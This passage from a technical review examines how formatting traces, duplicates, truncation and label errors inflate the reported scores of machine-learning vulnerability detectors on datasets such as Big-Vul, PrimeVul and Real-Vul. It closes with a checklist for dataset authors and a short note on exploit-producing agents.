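int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int len) {
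    if (len > 64)
        return -1;
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
    return 0;
}
```

The repaired version now differs only in its condition.

In *SCoPE*, Gonçalves, Dias and colleagues (2024) built a tool that parses C and C++ functions, standardises their whitespace, removes comments and replaces programmer-chosen names. They ran it on 15,649 functions from CVEfixes, another dataset built from fix commits. The parser failed on 3,614 (23%) because it could not handle macros, the abbreviations that C expands before compiling.

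Parsing failures can create a new trace. If functions that fail to parse stay in the dataset with their old layout, and one class fails more often, layout predicts the label again. Gonçalves, Dias and colleagues dropped these functions. After they also removed duplicates, 71% of the vulnerable functions and 76% of the non-vulnerable ones remained. Their rule for duplicates could explain the whole gap, but this cannot be confirmed because they do not report parsing failures by class.

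A formatter cannot restore text that an earlier script lost, such as the ends of the truncated functions that *LineVD* removed from Big-Vul. Recovering it requires extracting both classes again from the repositories with one script. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) did this for VulSpot, a dataset of 503,332 functions in 21 languages that they update every month. They retrieve each changed file from before and after the fix and use tree-sitter to extract the functions from both versions. Most non-vulnerable examples are functions from the same files that the fix did not change. This procedure is unlikely to introduce a formatting fault in only one class. However, VulSpot keeps the code as its programmers wrote it, so when a fix also tidies up spacing, the untidy version remains in the vulnerable class.

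Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, also use tree-sitter for their dataset of 30,637 Java methods. When a commit's source files are unavailable, their software reconstructs the code from the record of changed lines. That record contains little of the surrounding file, so reconstruction probably supplies more vulnerable and repaired methods than untouched ones. A model could then use any difference in the reconstructed text to help guess the label. They do not report how often the software reconstructed code this way. They also discard commits that only change formatting, but this filter works on whole commits, so it would keep a method that was only reformatted as part of a real fix.

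Renaming removes clues in the wording. With names numbered in order of appearance, the example becomes:

```c
int FUN0(char *VAR0, const char *VAR1, int VAR2) {
    if (VAR2 > 64)
        return -1;
    memcpy(VAR0, VAR1, VAR2);
    return 0;
}
```

The repaired version gets the same symbols because it adds no variable. A repair that adds one can shift the later numbers, as in the DeepWukong example. Using one numbering for both versions would prevent the shift but leave a gap in the vulnerable version, where the new variable is missing. Functions that nobody repaired would have no gaps, so a gap would mark the vulnerable class. Giving each name a permanent symbol across the dataset also fails, because the symbol for Juliet's "dataBadBuffer" would reveal the class just as the name does.

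Drawing the symbols at random for each function avoids all three problems. VAR17 might stand for a length in one function and a pointer in the next, so the numbers carry no information about the label. The number of distinct names can still differ between versions, but that difference is a property of the code itself.

### Why duplicates should go after normalisation

Dataset authors often find duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of each function's text. A single extra space changes the hash, so the two layouts of the vulnerable copy_name would count as different functions before reprinting and as the same function afterwards. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can label the test copy correctly by memorizing the training copy.

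DiverseVul's makers had already removed exact duplicates by hash, but *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection* (Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues, 2025) still found 7,901 duplicates after normalising the dataset's layout, comments and names. Copies like these also occur in ordinary software. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a vulnerable function from the "file" utility that reappeared in the reverse-engineering tool radare2 with a different name and layout. Existing tools for finding copied code missed this copy.

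Normalisation also reveals contradictory labels. In CVEfixes, Gonçalves, Dias and colleagues found 905 entries with a duplicate. Some differed only in comments or a function name but had opposite labels. They kept one copy from each group and, where the labels conflicted, chose the non-vulnerable one. This makes sense if the "fix" only renamed something, but every conflict then removes a sample from the vulnerable class. Ouchebara and Dupont keep the copy linked to the earliest published vulnerability and flag the conflict, which occurs in 4,682 entries. Some of these conflicts arose because developers later reverted a fix, so the vulnerable label was not always wrong.

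Their hash ignores whitespace, but the dataset keeps the original text, so normalised text can be used to compare functions without being used for training. To catch renamed copies, they also break each function into overlapping sequences of five tokens. Two functions count as near-copies if at least 80% of the distinct sequences in the pair appear in both.

Under a random split of VulSpot's C and C++ functions, 57% of the vulnerable test functions would have a near-copy in the training set. For 50% of them, that copy would be their own repaired version. Keeping all functions from one commit in the same part of the split lowers the 57% to 16%. Ouchebara and Dupont bring it to zero by excluding a function from the validation or test set if a near-copy is already in an earlier part.

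JavaVulBench uses the same 80% threshold, but Szolnoki and Antal acknowledge that their deduplicated split is currently equivalent to the random one. This is surprising because the dataset includes 4,964 repaired methods, and a repair usually changes little. The comparison either exempts pairs of vulnerable and repaired methods or misses them.

### What uniform cleaning can break

If a fix changed only comments, deleting them makes the "vulnerable" function identical to its repaired version, which shows that the label was wrong. VulSpot flags these functions so that users can exclude them. But if the two versions become identical only after a later step, that step probably deleted the flaw, as replacing numbers did in the earlier memcpy example. Comparing the versions after every step distinguishes the two cases.

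Cutting functions to length can also remove the flaw but leave the label, and Li and colleagues found that this can cause a non-negligible number of labelling errors.

Normalisation changes where code is truncated. According to *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, formatting takes up about 24.5% of tokens across several programming languages. At that rate, 510 tokens of code without formatting correspond to about 675 tokens of the original. Truncation at 510 tokens would therefore remove a flaw near token 600 from the raw code but not from the stripped code, so a retraining test would change both the formatting and how much of the program the model receives. To prevent this, researchers can choose which lines to keep before normalising and give both models the same lines.

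A model can also process the whole function in pieces. Bian and colleagues divide the function into overlapping windows of at most 128 tokens, put its signature in front of each, and combine the results. This window size is large enough for most repairs, since 97.9% of the changed blocks in PrimeVul's training set fit within 128 tokens.

No kind of cleaning removes differences in function length. To counter this, Bian and colleagues give their model the function's length as a separate input. During training, both versions in a patched pair receive the same length value, and the model is penalised if it does not score the vulnerable one higher. When the trained model classifies a function, it ignores the real length and averages its predictions over a fixed set of lengths. The model ranked 59.4% of PrimeVul's test pairs correctly, whereas the four standard models had stayed below 50%. Where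 the repair lengthened the function by more than 15%, however, it ranked only 48.4% correctly (up from CodeBERT's 25.8%), so the method weakened the shortcut without eliminating it. The code representation can still reveal length.

Clues in the code's structure are just as hard to remove. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) prepares Juliet by separating the safe and vulnerable code, deleting comments and package declarations, and disguising identifiers. None of these steps removes the static functions and cascades that Germano and colleagues found in nearly all of Juliet's safe files.

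Project style can also be a clue if the two classes come from different projects. For each vulnerable method, Szolnoki and Antal aim to include three non-vulnerable ones from the same file, two from the same project and one from a random project, which may follow different conventions. VulSpot avoids most of this problem by taking untouched functions from the same files as the vulnerable ones. This matters because the Linux kernel, which has a strict coding style, supplies 75% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions.

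### Measured effects

Gonçalves, Dias and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation on CVEfixes by training three models on the same deduplicated functions, once with the original text and once with the normalised text. CodeBERT's F1 fell from 52% to 51%, while CodeGPT stayed at 49% and NatGen at 53%. Half of the samples were vulnerable, so guessing would score about 50% and the models had hardly any performance to lose. The low scores on the original text suggest that CVEfixes has no formatting leak as strong as the one in LineVul's files, because at least one of the models should have learned such a leak.

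The later experiment on DiverseVul was similarly inconclusive. Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA 3.2 on a balanced sample of 10,000 functions, and normalisation raised its F1 from 62% to 63%. If their test set had 1,500 functions, as their description implies, one percentage point is about 15 functions and could easily be chance. They also compare their final F1 of 66%, after longer training, with the 47% that the DiverseVul paper reported for NatGen, but a much smaller share of the functions in NatGen's test data were vulnerable. On a balanced test set, flagging every function as vulnerable gives an F1 of 67%.

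Normalisation had a larger effect in a study of PHP, a language for web applications. In *RealVul*, Cao, Liao and Shang (2024) extracted the statements connected to a possible flaw, removed text strings they considered irrelevant, and gave variables generic names such as "var0" and "var1". They then compared the samples, ignoring spaces, and discarded those that were too similar. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers insert scripts into a web page, they also trained and tested five models without normalisation.

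| Model | Random split, raw | Random split, normalised | Unseen projects, raw | Unseen projects, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 73.2 | 83.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| StarCoder2-7b | 72.9 | 80.8 | 51.2 | 60.3 |
| StarCoder2-3b | 72.8 | 79.3 | 72.0 | 66.7 |
| CodeT5p-770m | 71.4 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 69.9 |
| CodeT5-base | 65.3 | 79.3 | 55.9 | 59.8 |

Normalisation raised F1 by up to 14 points. The average gain was 9.3 points under the random split but only 3.0 on unseen projects. This suggests that the gain didn't come from ignoring programmers' habits, which should have helped at least as much on unseen projects, where those habits differ most.

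Leakage between training and test data could also explain part of the 14 points. Cao and colleagues made their training data by inserting short vulnerable samples into harmless project code. For the unseen-project test, they made sure that no test sample was used as raw material, but they describe no such precaution for the random split. If training samples did contain pieces of test samples, renaming would have strengthened the leak by making the copies easier to match. The results on unseen projects are more trustworthy but less precise, since the reported recalls imply only 69 vulnerable test samples.

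*VISION* changes a detector's training data to try to stop it from using shortcuts. It starts with 13,778 PrimeVul functions associated with improper input validation, of which 429 are vulnerable. The language model GPT-4o-mini slightly edits each function to reverse its label, adding a flaw to a safe function or removing one from a vulnerable function. A graph-based detector classified 51.8% of the test functions correctly when trained only on original functions, and 97.8% when edited functions made up 40% of the training data.

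The edits may leave a trace of their own. GPT-4o-mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions in the combined dataset. A rule that flagged every edited function as vulnerable, without checking for a flaw, would therefore classify both functions correctly in 96.9% of the pairs. It would get both wrong in the rest, where the vulnerable function is the original. The table compares this rule with two of the trained detectors.

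| | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: flag every edited function | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on 50% edited functions | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Trained on 40% edited functions | 93.7% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |

The detector trained on equal shares behaves almost exactly like the rule. The other detector reverses no pairs, so it must use something else at least some of the time. *VISION* also repeats training samples until the classes are balanced among both originals and edits, so signs of editing should not help predict the label. But the training set has only about 340 vulnerable originals, and a network could memorise those and rely on signs of editing for everything else.

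Those signs can be obvious. In one printed example, the edit adds a parameter called "user_input" and a comment describing the new vulnerability. The comment may not reach the detector, which takes a graph of the code as input, but the parameter does. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs whose original code was vulnerable would show whether the detector recognises flaws or GPT-4o-mini's style.

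### A checklist for dataset authors

1. Extract both classes with the same script, and record any function that took a different route.
2. Take the non-vulnerable functions from the same files as the vulnerable ones where possible.
3. Run one formatter on everything, and count its failures in each class.
4. If you rename variables, draw the new names at random for each function.
5. Search for duplicates in normalised text before splitting the data, keep near-copies on the same side of the split, and flag conflicting labels.
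6. After every step, including the cut to length, check that each vulnerable function still differs from its repaired version.
7. If a language model writes samples, have it write the same share of each class.
8. Publish the original text and the scripts along with the processed version, and repeat the formatting counts on the final files.

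## How much of the reported performance was inflated?

Trimming spaces cut LineVul's F1 on Big-Vul from 0.90 to 0.40, so the most direct estimate is that formatting accounted for more than half of its score. Other studies report much larger falls, to an F1 as low as 0.02, but they changed several things at once, and some of those changes would also lower the score of a detector that recognised real flaws.

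### What each cause could contribute

Duplicates also inflate scores. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul's test set, about 134 of 1,055, have an exact copy in the training set once formatting differences are ignored. Even if LineVul detected all of these through memorisation alone, removing them would lower its F1 only from 0.90 to 0.89. LineVul finds far fewer vulnerable functions on trimmed code, so removing the same copies there could lower its F1 more, from 0.40 to 0.31. These estimates leave out near-copies.

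The base rate has a much larger effect. On entire codebases, where about 0.12% of functions are known to be vulnerable, LineVul's F1 would be about 0.47 even if its error rates stayed the same.

Drawing training and test functions from the same projects can also raise a score. In the PHP study by Cao, Liao and Shang, the five models trained on raw text averaged an F1 of 0.71 under a random split and 0.62 on unseen projects. The effect on Big-Vul could be larger or smaller.

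Wrong labels lower the score of a detector that finds real flaws, so they can't explain a score of 0.90 unless something else in the data also predicts the wrong labels.

| Cause | Estimated change in F1 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 0.90 to 0.40 | LineVul retrained on trimmed code |
| Exact copies | 0.90 to 0.89, or 0.40 to 0.31 after trimming | Upper limit calculated from the share of copies |
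| Base rate | 0.90 to 0.47 | Calculated for 0.12% vulnerable functions |
| Shared projects | 0.71 to 0.62 | PHP detectors, average of five models |
| Shared dates | Unknown | No separate test in these studies |
| Wrong labels | Unknown | Depends on what predicts the errors |

The estimates cannot be added up, because the effect of each cause depends on which others are still present.

Scores on a similar dataset help rule out some of these causes. *VulStyle* (Biringa, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested four transformers on both Big-Vul and DiverseVul, which also takes its labels from fix commits.

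| Model | F1 on Big-Vul | F1 on DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|
| VulStyle | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| UniXcoder | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| CodeBERT | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| VulBERTa-MLP | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The base rate cannot explain the gap, because only 3.1% of the functions in this Big-Vul test set are vulnerable, compared with 5.8% for DiverseVul, and that should make Big-Vul harder. Big-Vul's labels are also worse, with 25% of the checked vulnerable labels correct against 60% for DiverseVul. Big-Vul does have more exact copies (12.7% against 3.3%), but far too few to raise F1 by more than 0.5. Something else makes its labels unusually easy to predict. This is consistent with a formatting leak, although this comparison alone is not enough to identify which clue the model uses.

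### Real-Vul

The fall to 0.02 comes from Real-Vul, the dataset that Chakraborty and colleagues built to imitate scanning a whole project. They took the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in Big-Vul, sorted the vulnerable functions by fix date, and put the latest 20% in the test set. They then added the other functions from a later snapshot of each project and labelled them "uncertain".

LineVul, trained on Big-Vul, had a precision of 96% and a recall of 84% on Big-Vul's test data. On Real-Vul, the same model's precision fell to 1%, while its recall rose to 90%. It raised false alarms on 114,629 of the 913,249 uncertain functions (12.6%), compared with about 0.2% of the non-vulnerable functions in Big-Vul.

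The F1 of 0.02 therefore results from two changes combined. The lower base rate alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.47, and the higher rate of false alarms alone, at Big-Vul's base rate, would have reduced it to about 0.45.

The rise in false alarms has several possible causes. LineVul may have lost a formatting clue that had helped it recognise non-vulnerable functions. Real-Vul includes code from files that no security fix touched, which may look different from anything in Big-Vul. Chakraborty and colleagues extracted the uncertain functions with their own scripts, so the formatting may have been unfamiliar. They merged repeated spaces and line breaks to find functions with conflicting labels, but do not say whether the detectors received the merged text. Some false alarms may be undiscovered vulnerabilities, though almost certainly not 100,000 of them.

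The high recall is probably inflated. Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from Big-Vul, and LineVul was trained on a random 80% of Big-Vul. Chakraborty and colleagues do not mention removing the overlap. Unless they did, about four in five of the vulnerable test functions were in LineVul's training data.

They also trained LineVul on Real-Vul, which should show how well it does on familiar data. With all the training data, its precision, recall and F1 were zero. With equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions, they report 99% accuracy, 99% recall, 11% precision, an F1 of 20% and an AUC of 51.4%.

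These figures cannot all be right. A detector that finds 99% of the vulnerable functions and clears 99% of the others must have an AUC of at least 98%, but the reported AUC is 51.4%, which is close to guessing. The AUC may be a copying error, since DeepWukong has the same value in the row above. But Chakraborty and colleagues also write that this model labelled a large proportion of samples as vulnerable, which fits the low AUC and contradicts the high accuracy. If the AUC is correct, the model flagged nearly every sample and its F1 was well below 1%.

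A later result has a similar problem. LineVul's reported F1 rose to 46%, with 37% precision and 98% accuracy, after vulnerable samples padded with dead code (code that has no effect on the program's output) were added. On a test set of this size, 98% accuracy means at least 12,000 false alarms. Since the set contains only 1,110 vulnerable functions, precision could not exceed about 8%, well below the reported 37%.

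The size of the dataset is also unclear. Its description gives about 1.7 million uncertain functions, but the table of projects and the discussion of implications give a total of 270,919 functions. The larger number fits LineVul's original result better, because 114,629 false alarms in the smaller dataset would be incompatible with its reported accuracy of 89%. The fall from 0.90 to 0.02 is therefore plausible, but the results after retraining are too inconsistent to show how much of the loss LineVul could recover.

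### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, which addresses problems with labels, duplicates and dates together. They merged Big-Vul with three other datasets built from fix commits and compared functions after removing all whitespace. This let them discard duplicates and any functions in which the fix had changed only the formatting.

They then kept a vulnerable label only if the function met one of two conditions:

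- It was the only function that the fix commit changed.
- The US National Vulnerability Database named it in its description of the flaw, or named its file and the fix changed no other function there.

In manual checks of 50 functions per labelling rule, 86% of labels were correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 non-vulnerable functions. The oldest 80% of the data by commit date forms the training set and the newest 10% forms the test set, with all functions from one commit kept in the same set.

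Ding and colleagues trained five models on each dataset. StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5 have about seven billion parameters each, while the other three have at most 125 million.

| Model | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
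| StarCoder2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

StarCoder2's fall from 0.68 to 0.18 is a fairer measure of the inflation, because the model had trained on PrimeVul. The fall to 0.03, which the paper emphasises, also includes the effect of moving to unfamiliar data.

A program that flags every function would have an F1 of 0.05 on PrimeVul. Four of the five models trained on Big-Vul scored lower than that, and the fifth, CodeT5, scored only slightly higher. These models flagged too few functions, whereas LineVul flagged too many on Real-Vul. CodeBERT's scores imply that it flagged only about 108 of PrimeVul's 25,911 test functions, of which about 18 were vulnerable. Such low recall makes it seem even more likely that LineVul's 90% recall on Real-Vul came from overlap with its training data.

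The Big-Vul scores in the table are well below LineVul's 0.91, although Ding and colleagues describe using the same public split. This is probably because they added repaired functions to the test set. The five models' accuracy, F1 and results on patched pairs all imply that 5.3% of the test functions were vulnerable. Adding one repaired version of each vulnerable function to LineVul's test set gives the same share, 1,055 of 19,919.

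If so, about 520 of CodeBERT's 575 false alarms were on repaired functions and about 50 were on the other 17,809 functions. Without the repaired functions, its F1 would be about 0.81. The other models would score between 0.76 and 0.85, so most of the gap to LineVul would disappear.

This also weakens the case that LineVul relied on trailing spaces to detect vulnerabilities. Bian and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.57 for CodeBERT without those spaces, but their data also included repaired functions. Ding and colleagues' result of 0.63 suggests that the repaired functions account for most of the difference between 0.57 and LineVul's score.

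PrimeVul's lower base rate explains almost none of the drop in CodeBERT's F1 from Big-Vul to PrimeVul. Most of CodeBERT's false alarms on Big-Vul were on repaired functions, which are rarer in PrimeVul, as vulnerable functions are. With the same error rates, its F1 on PrimeVul would still be between 0.61 and 0.64. Removing the exact copies would lower its Big-Vul score by about 0.05 at most. The rest of the drop to 0.21 must come from the new labels, the split by date, near-copies and the loss of whatever clue Big-Vul contained. Ding and colleagues changed all of these together, so their results do not isolate the effect of formatting.

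The patched pairs suggest that the lost clue was important. On Big-Vul, the models classified both versions correctly in 23% to 41% of pairs and both incorrectly in 1% to 4%. After training on PrimeVul, they classified both versions correctly in 1% to 3% of its pairs. PrimeVul's pairs are harder because the two versions must share at least 80% of their text, but a model that had learned to recognise repairs should have classified more than 3% of them correctly.

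Ding and colleagues do not say whether their models received the original whitespace. If the models did not, CodeBERT's estimated 0.81 would mean that Big-Vul contains a strong clue other than whitespace, as the 0.86 from word counts also suggests. The trimming experiment would then overstate how much of the score depends on formatting alone.

### How far the scores spread

Other researchers have repeated LineVul's score, compared new detectors with it or built on the same data. Their results are affected only if they used the untrimmed files, but few describe in their papers how they handled whitespace.

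| Work | F1 on Big-Vul | Evidence about whitespace | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Tantithamthavorn | 0.91 | Released files are untrimmed | Yes |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, rerun of LineVul | 0.90 | Used LineVul's released files | Yes |
| Al Debeyan and colleagues | 0.92 and 0.96 | Left the indentation unchanged | Yes |
| *StagedVulBERT* | 0.92 | No description of trimming for its own model | Not shown |
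| Biringa and colleagues | 0.95 | No description of trimming | Not shown |

*StagedVulBERT* reports a 6.58% improvement over the best earlier detector, which implies an F1 of about 0.87 for that detector. This is in line with the paper's rerun of LineVul without the one-sided removal of indentation, so the comparison avoids the most obvious fault in LineVul's preprocessing, but trailing spaces or other clues may remain.

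In one experiment in the paper, the researchers divided Big-Vul into ten parts, trained on one part at a time and tested on another. With about 1,090 vulnerable functions in training, the detector reached an average F1 of 0.86, or about 0.70 without prior training on other code. By contrast, Ding and colleagues' models trained on 5,574 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and scored about 0.20. A network that starts with no knowledge of C is unlikely to learn to recognise many kinds of flaws from 1,090 examples, so Big-Vul probably still contained an easy clue. That clue may not have been formatting, and duplicates could also have raised the scores.

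Biringa and colleagues list LineVul's published score of 0.91 beside 0.95 for their own model, VulStyle, but the two scores come from different test sets. LineVul's has 18,864 functions, of which 5.6% are vulnerable, and VulStyle's has 33,050, of which 3.1% are. The four-point gain therefore doesn't reliably measure VulStyle's improvement over LineVul, even if whitespace played no part in VulStyle's result.

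VulStyle combines a function's text with parts of its syntax tree and a list of "style" features. The listed features are types of statements, expressions and declarations, and none of them measures spacing. Biringa and colleagues report that VulStyle's F1 falls to 0.47 without the tree and style features, but plain CodeBERT, which also receives only text, scored 0.84 in the same paper. VulStyle's low text-only score is thus more likely to reflect how they trained it than a lack of clues in the text.

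An affected classifier can also be part of a larger system. In *LocVul*, Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues train CodeBERT on the 188,636 functions in LineVul's copy of Big-Vul and describe no cleaning before tokenisation. A second model then picks out the vulnerable lines in the functions that CodeBERT flags. They argue that the second model does not inherit false patterns from CodeBERT. This is reasonable for a formatting mark that covers a whole function, since such a mark does not help the second model choose between lines. But if CodeBERT relies on the mark, it will pass the wrong functions to the second model when run on ordinary code.

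### How common are such problems?

Most datasets have not been checked as thoroughly as Big-Vul. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) examined 93 vulnerability datasets in detail, 90 of which could have problems with overlap between training and test data. The papers for 49 of the 90 do not address the problem. Another five use a random split without removing duplicates, so 54 (60%) report no effective protection. Only 13 split by date and three by project.

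The labels are often unchecked as well. Of the 36 datasets of code samples whose labels Nong and colleagues could assess, 14 had labels confirmed by human review or by running the code. They see no sign of improvement. Labels were confirmed in three of the eight datasets published up to 2023 and two of the seven from 2026, although these groups are too small to establish a trend.

Nong and colleagues deliberately chose influential and unusual datasets, so the percentages do not describe the whole field. They grade datasets on six qualities, such as realism and availability, but none covers formatting differences between the classes. A dataset could do well on all six and still have a leak like LineVul's, and it is unknown how many do.

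### Agents that run the code

These findings concern classifiers that learn from labelled functions. They are not evidence against AI agents that search a program for flaws and prove them by running it. A misleading pattern such as indentation might lead an agent to look in the wrong place, but it cannot make an exploit work. If the agent produces an input that makes the program write outside a buffer, anyone can check the result by running the program on that input again.

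Nong and colleagues describe several systems that work this way. PBFuzz combines an AI agent with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs. It triggered 57 of 129 known vulnerabilities in the Magma benchmark, including 17 that no earlier method had reached. ChainDelta produced working exploits for 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities in Ethereum software. It also found four that nobody had disclosed, which could not have resulted from a label leak because they had no labels.

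Dataset quality also matters when language models are used as plain classifiers. When Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4 on PrimeVul's patched pairs, it classified both versions correctly in 13% of pairs at best. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it was given only the text of a single function, which it could not run. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a current agent with access to the whole program would perform.
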